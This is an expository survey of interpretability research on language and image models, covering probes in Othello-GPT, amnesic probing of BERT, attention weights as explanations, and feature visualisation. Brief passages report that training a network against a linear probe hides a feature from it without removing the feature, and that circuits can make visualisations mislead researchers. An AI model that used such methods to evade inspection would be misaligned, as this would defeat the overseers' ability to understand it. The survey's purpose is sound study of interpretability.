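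The result also holds beyond the original model. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained new models on Othello and on variants with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked in each game. In models trained on two games, probe directions from one game steered play in the other almost as well as the other game's own directions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the test to seven language models and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

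*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) found that the 192 probe directions (three for each of 64 squares) are not independent. A probe that combines a vector for each square with a vector for each state reached the same 99% accuracy with 42% fewer parameters, and its parameters reproduced the linear directions. Edits with either type of probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, the researchers tried a range of edit strengths for each test position, so the result doesn't show how well a single fixed strength would work.

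The model may not always work out the board before the legal moves, which is the order *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives in its summary of the usual account. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. This becomes more common as the game goes on, and the probes become less accurate. The model may have a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But it doesn't rely only on the shortcut, since editing the board in the second half of the game still left 0.11 errors, against 1.99 with no edit.

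The model is also less reliable late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises to 7.1% by move 58. This is a stricter test than checking whether the top prediction is legal.

A probe can read a model's board state fairly accurately even if the model behaves inconsistently. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 110,000 championship games, and a nonlinear probe classified 90.6% of board squares correctly. Yet Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a championship-trained model failed to treat identical boards as the same state when different moves had led to them. The model also produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

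Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn a new task. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled the rest. A model that uses the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, their trained transformer scored 0.703 on this, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained transformer scored 0.624 at telling different boards apart, well below the untrained one's 0.843. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves.

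These results are compatible with the steering experiments because the two test different things. Steering shows that the stored board controls the next move. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model uses the board when it is trained further on another task, and it seems that it mostly does not. Their models were also weaker at Othello than the original, with legal top predictions about 90% of the time. The evidence supports the claim that Othello-GPT uses a linearly stored board to choose moves, but not that it has a general understanding of Othello that it applies to every task.

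### A feature stored as a distance from zero

In Othello-GPT, new labels were enough to make the linear probe work. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 challenge from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, contains a network on which a linear probe fails even though the obvious label is the right one. The network takes a short text and answers eight yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the text is a question, names a person or mentions a food. It answers each correctly more than 95% of the time.

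At a middle layer with 64 units, linear probes for seven of the eight features had an AUC of at least 0.995, and small nonlinear probes did no better. For the eighth feature, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe's AUC was 0.487, about the same as guessing, and the nonlinear probe's was 0.987. The later layers receive only this layer's activation, and the network's output for the country feature is still correct, so we know without an intervention that the network uses the information.

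The network stores "country" on the same axis as "food". The sign of the activation along this axis shows whether the text mentions a food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. Texts with a country lie close to zero on either side, and texts without one lie further out. A linear probe can only put a single threshold on the axis, and wherever the threshold is, at least one side contains both texts with a country and texts without one.

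A simplified formula shows what this has in common with Othello. Let f be +1 if the text mentions a food and −1 if not, let c be the same for countries, and let a and b be constants with a > b > 0. The position along the axis is

s = f(a − bc) = af − b·fc.

The country label c appears only in the product fc. In the test data, the four combinations of food and country were about equally common (between 365 and 386 texts each), so s averages zero both with and without a country. Squaring it solves the problem:

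s² = a² + b² − 2abc,

which is a linear function of c. In the actual network, the squared food score alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976.

Developers can also deliberately train a network to encode a feature this way. A follow-up experiment trained a new network with a penalty that applied whenever a linear classifier could read "country" from a two-dimensional part of its activations. After training, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.519, but a nonlinear probe still had 0.974, and the network's output on the country question was correct 94.9% of the time. Developers who train a network against a linear probe may therefore change how it stores some information without removing any of it.

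### What a more flexible probe costs

A nonlinear probe would have prevented both false negatives, but its success is harder to interpret. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the main worry about Li and colleagues' original result, that the probe may have computed the board itself. A powerful enough probe could do this from any activations that preserve the list of moves. The untrained network's activations also preserve information about the moves, but the same type of probe got 25.4% of squares wrong, so it could not work out the flips from these activations. The interventions are stronger evidence against this worry. Without such checks, a flexible probe's score may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned, as with the probe that memorised 92.8% of random word labels.

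A nonlinear probe is also weaker evidence of what later layers can read. The next layer can use a linearly decodable property directly, but a property that only a nonlinear probe finds takes at least one more step of computation, which the network may never perform. In the puzzle network, the later layers must perform it to answer the country question. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe recovered "black" and "white" with 98.7% accuracy, but the model can choose legal moves without working out absolute colours, so it may not use this information even though it is present. Vafa and colleagues make the same general point, that when several descriptions of the board are decodable, a probe cannot show which one the model relies on.

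Flexible probes also need more data. Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions per square. The linear "mine or theirs" probe still reached 99% accuracy, but the nonlinear "black or white" probe reached only 89%, compared with the 98% that earlier researchers got with more data.

A nonlinear probe is most useful alongside a linear one. A much higher score from the nonlinear probe suggests that the information is present in a form the linear probe cannot read. The researcher can then look for the simplest change that closes the gap. That change was a new set of labels for Othello-GPT and the square of a single number for the puzzle network. Either change gives the researcher a specific variable to test with an intervention, which a high score from a flexible probe does not.

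## Word properties in BERT: probe accuracy against the damage done by removal

Othello-GPT needs the state of the board to choose legal moves, so storing it is useful. Networks also store properties that are useless for their task, and probes find those about as easily.

### Properties that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they took a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built one similar subset in which every subject was singular and another in which every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on random samples of the full dataset that were the same size as the subsets.

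They then trained probes (with one hidden layer, so not linear) to tell past from present or singular from plural. Guessing would score 50%. These are the results for a network that averages its activations over the words of a sentence:

| Property | Probe accuracy if the property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy if it was constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
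| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four kinds of network tested, the largest difference was 2.6 points. The probes could not succeed by memorising which verbs were past and which nouns were plural, because the relevant words in the test data did not appear in the probes' training data.

Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with, which were pretrained on a large amount of text. When the same network started with random vectors instead and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random vectors, accuracy was about the same whether tense varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%). Some of the 13 points above chance may come from the architecture alone, as with the random BERT.

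Ravichander and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an artificial task. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. They inserted a letter c into a random half of the strings, regardless of the right answer. Probes could still detect the c well above chance. The probes did worse on smaller networks, although those networks were just as good at the task. This suggests that training does little to make a network discard an irrelevant property unless its capacity is limited.

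### Removing a property from BERT

Ravichander and colleagues could make a property useless because they controlled the training data. With a finished model such as BERT, a researcher can instead delete the property from the activations and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for six properties of words:

1. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's last-layer activations.
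2. They deleted the directions that the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe could do little better than always guessing the most common label.
3. They passed the edited activations to BERT's output step and counted how often it still predicted the right word.
4. They deleted the same number of random directions from the original activations, to find out how much damage any deletion of that size would do.
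5. They added the true label back to the edited activations and retrained the output step, to check whether the loss of that label could explain the damage.

The second step is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020). To delete a single direction w from an activation x, it computes

Px = x − (w·x / w·w) w.

The weighted sum w·Px is then zero for every input, so the old probe gives the same output every time. Another direction usually still predicts the property in part, so the method trains a new probe, deletes its direction too, and repeats. The full edit is the product of all the projections. For a property with many labels, each round deletes one direction per label. Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, so INLP deleted 264 directions in 22 rounds.

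In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy before (%) | After random deletion (%) | After deleting the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (dependency) | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
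| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entity type | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

The clearest contrast is between phrase starts and coarse part of speech. A probe predicted whether a word starts a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, 26 points better than always guessing the most common label. Yet deleting this information did not lower word accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%, and it barely changed BERT's probabilities for all the other words. The probe for coarse part of speech was only seven points more accurate, but deleting that property lowered word accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4.5 for random deletion.

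The errors also look like those of a model that has lost part-of-speech information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT and deleted coarse part-of-speech information, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In sentences they inspected, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

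The result for phrase starts applies only to the last layer, after which BERT has little left to compute. With the word hidden, deleting phrase starts at the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random deletion. The largest losses came from deleting them at layers 5 and 7. BERT may use phrase boundaries in the middle layers and then keep them in later layers without using them.

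Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to which layers mattered for part of speech. When the word was visible, probes predicted part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11, a drop of 41 points. When the word was hidden, layer 3 was among the most important, although probes became accurate only towards the last layers.

### A rank correlation on six items

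Elazar and colleagues also compared the six properties as a group. They report a Spearman correlation of "8.5" between probe accuracy and importance, with a p-value of 0.871, and conclude that the two are not correlated. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the figure is presumably a percentage. If we rank the properties by probe accuracy and by the points of word accuracy lost, the squared rank differences add up to 38, and

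ρ = 1 − (6 × 38) / (6 × 35) = −0.09.

Ranking them by the accuracy that remains, instead of the accuracy lost, reverses the sign and gives the paper's figure.

Six items are far too few to show that there is no relation. Taking the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation, adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back gives an approximate 95% interval. With n = 6 the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction.

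The coefficient also depends heavily on how one measures a probe's success. Named entity type has the highest probe accuracy, 93.53%, but always answering "not a name" would score 86.09%. The next table recalculates the coefficient after subtracting the score for guessing the most common label, and also gives the coefficient for the number of directions deleted.

| Ranked against the points of word accuracy lost | ρ, word visible | ρ, word hidden |
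|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| Probe accuracy minus the most common label's share | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Number of directions deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Subtracting a baseline changes a correlation from −0.71 to 0.71. With so few properties, none of the figures for probe accuracy is very reliable, but they don't support the claim that probe scores are unrelated to importance.

The last row shows that, in both settings, ranking the properties by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by how many directions INLP deleted. The damage ranking may therefore reflect the size of each deletion more than BERT's reliance on each property. Counting only the damage beyond what random deletion causes reduces this problem, and with the word visible, that measure has a correlation of 0.58 with raw probe accuracy. Elazar and colleagues warn that the unequal deletions make it hard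 to say which property matters most. The contrast between phrase starts and part of speech is better evidence against relying on probe scores, because it doesn't depend on a ranking.

### How much of the damage comes from the method

The dependency result is the least convincing of the six. INLP deleted 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, which lowered accuracy to 7.05%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it almost as much, to 12.31%. Adding the true labels back restored accuracy only to 73.78%, so the deletion must have removed other useful information.

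*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Its INLP runs needed more rounds, and random deletion did more damage than INLP for two properties. Accuracy fell to 4.67% with random deletion and 8.74% with INLP for dependency, and to 4.86% and 14.60% for fine part of speech. Under the original paper's rule, these results give no evidence that BERT uses either property. The replication did reproduce the original result for coarse part of speech.

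However, the random control is probably too harsh when the number of directions is this large, because it deletes more than INLP does with the same number of directions. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so 779 of them, the number used for dependency, remove all 768 dimensions. INLP's directions do overlap. In a version of the experiment with the word hidden, 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425.

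Other methods need far fewer directions. Mean projection, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed as a replacement for INLP, takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all other labels, and deletes the resulting directions once. LEACE is a related method with a proof that it removes all linearly decodable information about the property. All three methods brought the linear probe down to within four points of always guessing the most common label, or below it, but they did very different amounts of damage:

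| Property | Word accuracy after INLP (%) | After mean projection (%) | After LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 8.74 | 79.49 | 86.82 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60 | 65.39 | 70.96 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 | 86.87 | 90.18 |

Mean projection and LEACE deleted 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties. Deleting as many random directions left accuracy above 93.7% in every case, which strengthens the evidence that BERT uses all three properties. But the effects are much smaller than with INLP. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP in this experiment, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. Removing fine part of speech also now lowers accuracy more than removing dependency, reversing their earlier order.

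### Damage to a classifier that never used the property

INLP can also do damage when a network doesn't use the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on features of the main task even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. INLP then deletes some of the task features too.

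Suppose, for example, that each activation has two entries. The sign of the first gives the property and the sign of the second gives the right answer to the task. The data contain equal numbers of four points: (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The property and the answer are uncorrelated, and a classifier that reads only the second entry gets every answer right.

A probe could predict the property perfectly from the first entry alone. But Elazar and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin, where the margin is the distance to the nearest points. Using only the first entry gives a margin of 1, while weighting both entries equally gives √2, about 1.41, because the second entry helps separate the two points closest to the boundary. The probe therefore learns the direction (1, 1), and INLP deletes it. The four points become (0, 0),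 (0, 0), (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The task classifier can now only guess on the first two, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, although it never used the property.

Mean projection would avoid the error here. The average activation is (2, 0) for points with the property and (−2, 0) for points without it, so mean projection would delete only the first entry. If the property and the answer were correlated, the averages would also differ in the second entry, and mean projection would damage performance on the task too.

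Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on real classifiers that did not use the property being removed. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was whether the sentence contained a negation such as "never". They had trained the classifier on data in which that property was constant, so removing it with INLP should not have changed the classifier's accuracy. Instead, accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the data used for the probe. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

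Comparing INLP with random deletion wouldn't reveal this mistake, because random directions don't single out task features. Adding the true labels back is more informative, and for coarse part of speech it raised BERT's word accuracy from 61.92% to 97.26%. One of 12 labels can't identify a word, so most of the information about the words must have survived the deletion. But retraining the output step may also have repaired some unrelated damage, so this doesn't show that losing part of speech caused the whole 32-point loss. All of these methods also leave in place any information that a linear probe can't detect.

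### Categories in newer language models

In newer models, too, how well a property can be decoded does not always match how much it influences the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied how four models represent an item's membership in a category, such as Osaka being part of Japan. The items were places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and the study kept only those that the model under test could assign to the right category in a multiple-choice question.

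For each category, they computed a direction from the model's activations, using a linear approximation of the step from an item to its category. To measure accuracy, they took the activation for a new item, such as "Paris", and checked whether the direction with the largest dot product was the right one, "part of France". To measure influence, they subtracted that direction at every layer and added another, such as "part of Germany". The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table gives averages over the five subject areas.

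| Model | Accuracy | Successful edits | Successful edits with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.014 |

The directions clearly influence all four models, since edits using random directions of the same length almost never succeed. But accuracy is a poor guide to how much influence they have. Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same accuracy, yet edits succeed 35% of the time in one and 56% in the other. The gap between accuracy and success rate is widest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where accuracy is 0.76 and the success rate is 0.12. The two measures have different scales, so the difference between them does not measure unused information.

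A failed edit shows only that the edit did not change the answer. The model had already answered the question about that item correctly, so the failure doesn't mean that it lacks the knowledge or doesn't use it. The model may also rely on directions other than the edited one, or the edit may have been too weak.

Success also depends on which layers are edited. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues computed the directions from activations at layer 12. Editing only layers 1 to 10 succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 4% for editing only layers 12 to 21. By layer 12, the model has probably already extracted from the item's name the information that later computation uses, though the category is still readable there.

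The wording of the prompt also changed the success rate. When plain statements such as "Osaka is part of" replaced multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 14B's average success rate rose from 0.35 to 0.62, still the lowest of the four models, while its accuracy rose only from 0.74 to 0.84.

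## Rank correlation as a test of pathways: attention weights and feature visualisations

The correlation between probe accuracy and importance in BERT was based on only six properties. Attention weights provide far more data, because researchers can rank the words in every text by weight and compare that ranking with one based on how much each word affects the output.

### Attention weights as a ranking of words

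Attention lets a network combine information from many positions in a text. The network computes an activation hₜ for each word t, gives each word a score, and converts the scores into weights αₜ, which are positive and add up to 1. The attention step then outputs the weighted sum

h = Σ αₜhₜ.

In a text classifier, a final linear step predicts the answer from h. The attention weights are easy to display as a heat map over the text, and many papers presented the highly weighted words as the reason for a prediction.

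Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions, so the activation at each word can depend on the whole text. They compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The first, the gradient, is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The second, leave-one-out importance, is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. For contrast, they also tested an averaging network, in which each word's activation depends only on that word. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between attention and each measure, with a range where the classes differ.

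| Task (dataset) | Average length in tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
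| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A tau of 0.37 means that just over two thirds of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The correlation was statistically significant for at least 99% of IMDb reviews but only about 59% of SST sentences, although tau was slightly higher for SST. This is because the reviews are longer, and with more words even a weak correlation is significant.

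The averaging network's design partly explains its higher scores. Its output depends on Σ αₜ(θ·hₜ), where θ is the weight vector of the final step. Since hₜ depends only on word t, the gradient for that word is αₜ multiplied by another factor, so words with large weights tend to have large gradients. In a BiLSTM, a word can also influence the output through the activations at every other position. The weight on "was" may therefore scale an activation that contains information about "waste".

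Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one test they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts with a large weight on one word, shuffling barely changed the output, and the search often found almost completely different weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. Shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words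 in these notes are strong evidence by themselves.

### Two replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement test. A trained component computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. The search could also change the weights in many ways. An average IMDb review has 179 weights, and requiring them to add up to 1 and give the same single output still leaves 177 independent ways to change them.

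Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. This was harder but still possible. On IMDb, one such network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a possible 0.69.

They also gave various sets of attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On IMDb, its F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights and 0.700 with an adversarial network's weights. So the original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, but this does not show how much the BiLSTM's own output depends on them. The result also varied between datasets. For classifying types of anaemia, the adversarial weights worked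 as well as the original ones.

Another of their tests shows that tau indicates little about the size of an effect. They retrained the BiLSTMs with equal attention weights on every word. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. The drop was about 17 times as large for diabetes, but the two tasks had similar taus. The networks could adapt to equal weights during retraining, so this test measures how much each task benefits from learned attention, not the effect of removing it from a trained network.

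Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked more narrowly whether the weights correctly rank the activations that go into the attention step. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. In networks whose last attention step combines sentences, deleting only the top-weighted sentence changed the decision in about 8 to 12% of texts where deleting a random one did not. The reverse happened in under 3%. In 84 to 90% of texts, neither deletion changed the decision.

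They then deleted items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer deletions than a random order, but ranking by gradients often needed fewer still. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between positions before attention), the number of texts on which gradients needed fewer deletions was at least 1.6 times the number on which attention did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This supports the explanation that a BiLSTM spreads the information from a few words over many positions.

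So attention was a noisy guide to importance in these networks, and a poor one for some tasks. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 review, cites an evaluation in which attention agreed with importance measures on tasks with two texts but not on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace's figures do not show that division, since the taus for SNLI and CNN, which have two texts, are no higher than those for single-text tasks. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests using methods designed to measure which words mattered, such as gradients, instead of attention.

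### Attention in transformers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) tested two ways of combining a transformer's attention weights across layers. Both had higher Spearman correlations with gradients and deletion effects than the raw weights did. However, on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, all the correlations with gradients were very low. In newer models, attention rollout, one of the two methods, mostly picks out a few unimportant tokens, according to *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025).

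Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, explain why a large weight can have a small effect. Each weight multiplies a vector v, and the sum of these products is the layer's attention output o. A token's contribution in the direction of o is

c = α · (‖v‖ / ‖o‖) · cos(o, v),

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A heavily weighted vector contributes little if it is short or at right angles to the output, and it counts against the output if it points the other way. In four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they deleted tokens in order of importance according to four measures, from raw attention to the size of c. Raw attention was the worst predictor of the damage, and adding the angle brought the largest improvement.

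They excluded "sink" tokens from this test. These tokens, usually the first in a text, get a lot of attention but carry little meaning. A sink's contribution to the output is small, but shrinking the first token's vector towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B made the model steadily worse at predicting text. That vector partly cancels the combined effect of many small weights on other tokens, so a low contribution score does not guarantee a small effect either.

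Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared attention with patching in a small transformer that sorts elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. Each curve is represented by a list of 128 numbers. Prime-numbered positions receive more attention, as expected, because their values determine all the others. But attention did not identify the most influential primes. In the head that Konda reports, position 11 had the largest weight, 0.101, yet patching it restored less than 1% of the difference in output between two curves. Position 31 had the largest patching effect, 3.4%, and a weight below 0.01.

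The 2024 paper *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* concludes that the debate neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable. In practice, researchers now distinguish more clearly between forming hypotheses and testing them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention weights as a source of hypotheses, which researchers need to test by ablation.

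### Ten words, two of which matter

Attention can rank the important words correctly and still have a low tau, because tau gives every pair of words equal weight. Suppose a text has ten words. Deleting the most important one changes the output by 0.4, deleting the next changes it by 0.2, and deleting any of the other eight changes it by less than 0.001. Attention ranks the top two correctly but puts the other eight in random order.

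There are 45 pairs of words. The pair formed by the top two is in the right order, and so are the 16 pairs that combine one of them with one of the others. Of the 28 pairs among the unimportant words, half are in the right order on average. The expected value is therefore

τ = (31 − 14) / 45 = 0.38.

That is about the average on IMDb, even though attention in this example correctly ranks every word that matters. Suppose instead that attention ranks the eight unimportant words perfectly but puts the two important ones last.

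| Attention ranking | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Two important words first, the rest in random order (average) | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Two important words last, the rest in the right order | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The second ranking is useless as an explanation, but its tau is only 0.09 lower. Spearman's rho distinguishes the two rankings better because it squares the differences in rank, and the important words have moved eight places.

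The problem is worse in long texts. If attention ranks the top k of n words correctly and the others randomly, the expected tau is

τ = 1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For a review of 179 words, five of which matter, this is only 0.06, so the IMDb result reflects more than agreement about five words. A correlation of 0.37 would require the top 37 words to be ranked correctly if the rest were in random order.

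Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may lower tau and that agreement on the top few words may still be strong. They argue that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, yet that correlation is generally more than 0.2 higher than attention's correlation with either. But gradients and leave-one-out both measure how the output responds to a word, so they can agree on the order of words whose effects are negligible, and their agreement does not show that attention misranks the important words. Serrano and Smith's deletion test is better evidence because it starts at the top of the ranking and measures the effect on the decision.

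### Do feature visualisations follow the same path as photographs?

Rank correlation can also compare a network's activity on two inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used it to test feature visualisation, a method for finding what a unit in an image classifier responds to. The method starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the unit's activation. If the result looks like feathers, a researcher may conclude that the unit detects feathers in photographs.

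Geirhos and colleagues first built a network in which this conclusion is false. They began with Inception-V1, an image classifier, and took one unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the visualisation process. With a large constant k, the rest of the circuit works like this, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

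B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A responds to feathers. During visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0 and the resulting image is a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to rearrange the visualisations of the whole last layer, and a variant to produce the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

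A second method needs no classifier. In ResNet-50, another image network, Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive for photographs but respond to the much stronger activations that visualisation produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

These networks show that photographs and visualisations can take separate paths to the same unit. To check whether this happens in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues recorded the activations in each layer of the original Inception-V1. For each pair of images, they computed Spearman's correlation across all the values in the layer. They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and photographs with visualisations of the same class. They then rescaled the last of these averages:

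similarity = (ρ_visualisation − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different).

A score of 1 means that a visualisation of a cat is as similar to a photograph of a cat as two such photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means that the visualisation is only as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of something else is. The scores were near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

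The study covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations each, and compared only a sample of the possible pairs. The largest layer has 802,816 values, and Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would take about 1,800 years. They preferred Spearman to Pearson because they wanted to know whether the same units were relatively active, regardless of whether the activations were proportional. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity led to the same conclusion, so the result does not depend on using ranks.

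The visualisations might have scored low because they are unusual images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the photographs in the two baselines with less familiar ones, including some from classes the network had never seen. Photographs of the same class were still more similar to each other than visualisations were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of dataset does not explain the result, though visualisations may be stranger than any of these photographs.

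The low scores are good evidence that visualisations and photographs produce different overall activity in most layers, but weaker evidence about the path to a particular unit. A layer may have thousands of active units, of which only a few affect the "cat" output, and those few could respond the same way to both kinds of image. The correlation could also be high even when the paths differ. In the artificial network, B and C completely determine which signal reaches A, but in a layer with thousands of other units, they would hardly change the correlation. The test could therefore miss a single circuit of the kind that inspired it. Patching some units' activations from the visualisation into the run on a photograph would be a more direct test.

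Geirhos and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for a visualisation to be reliable. For example, a unit might respond to grass because all the cows in the training photographs stood on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

### Effect size, causation and distorted scores

A rank correlation shows a shared order, not the size of an effect, including when it compares rankings of a model's internal features. Konda found that one neuron's input weights matched a formula from number theory with a Spearman correlation of 0.997 but a Pearson correlation of 0.952, so the order matched almost perfectly and the sizes less well. A rank correlation also cannot show which quantity influences the other, because swapping them leaves it unchanged.

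Pooling different groups can create a correlation or hide one. Suppose five items are higher than five others on both measures, but the order within each group is random. The two measures agree on the order of all 25 pairs across the groups and, on average, half of the 20 pairs within them. The expected tau is therefore 25/45, or 0.56, even though the measures are unrelated within each group. Geirhos and colleagues need their different-class baseline for a similar reason, since some units may be strongly active for almost any image.

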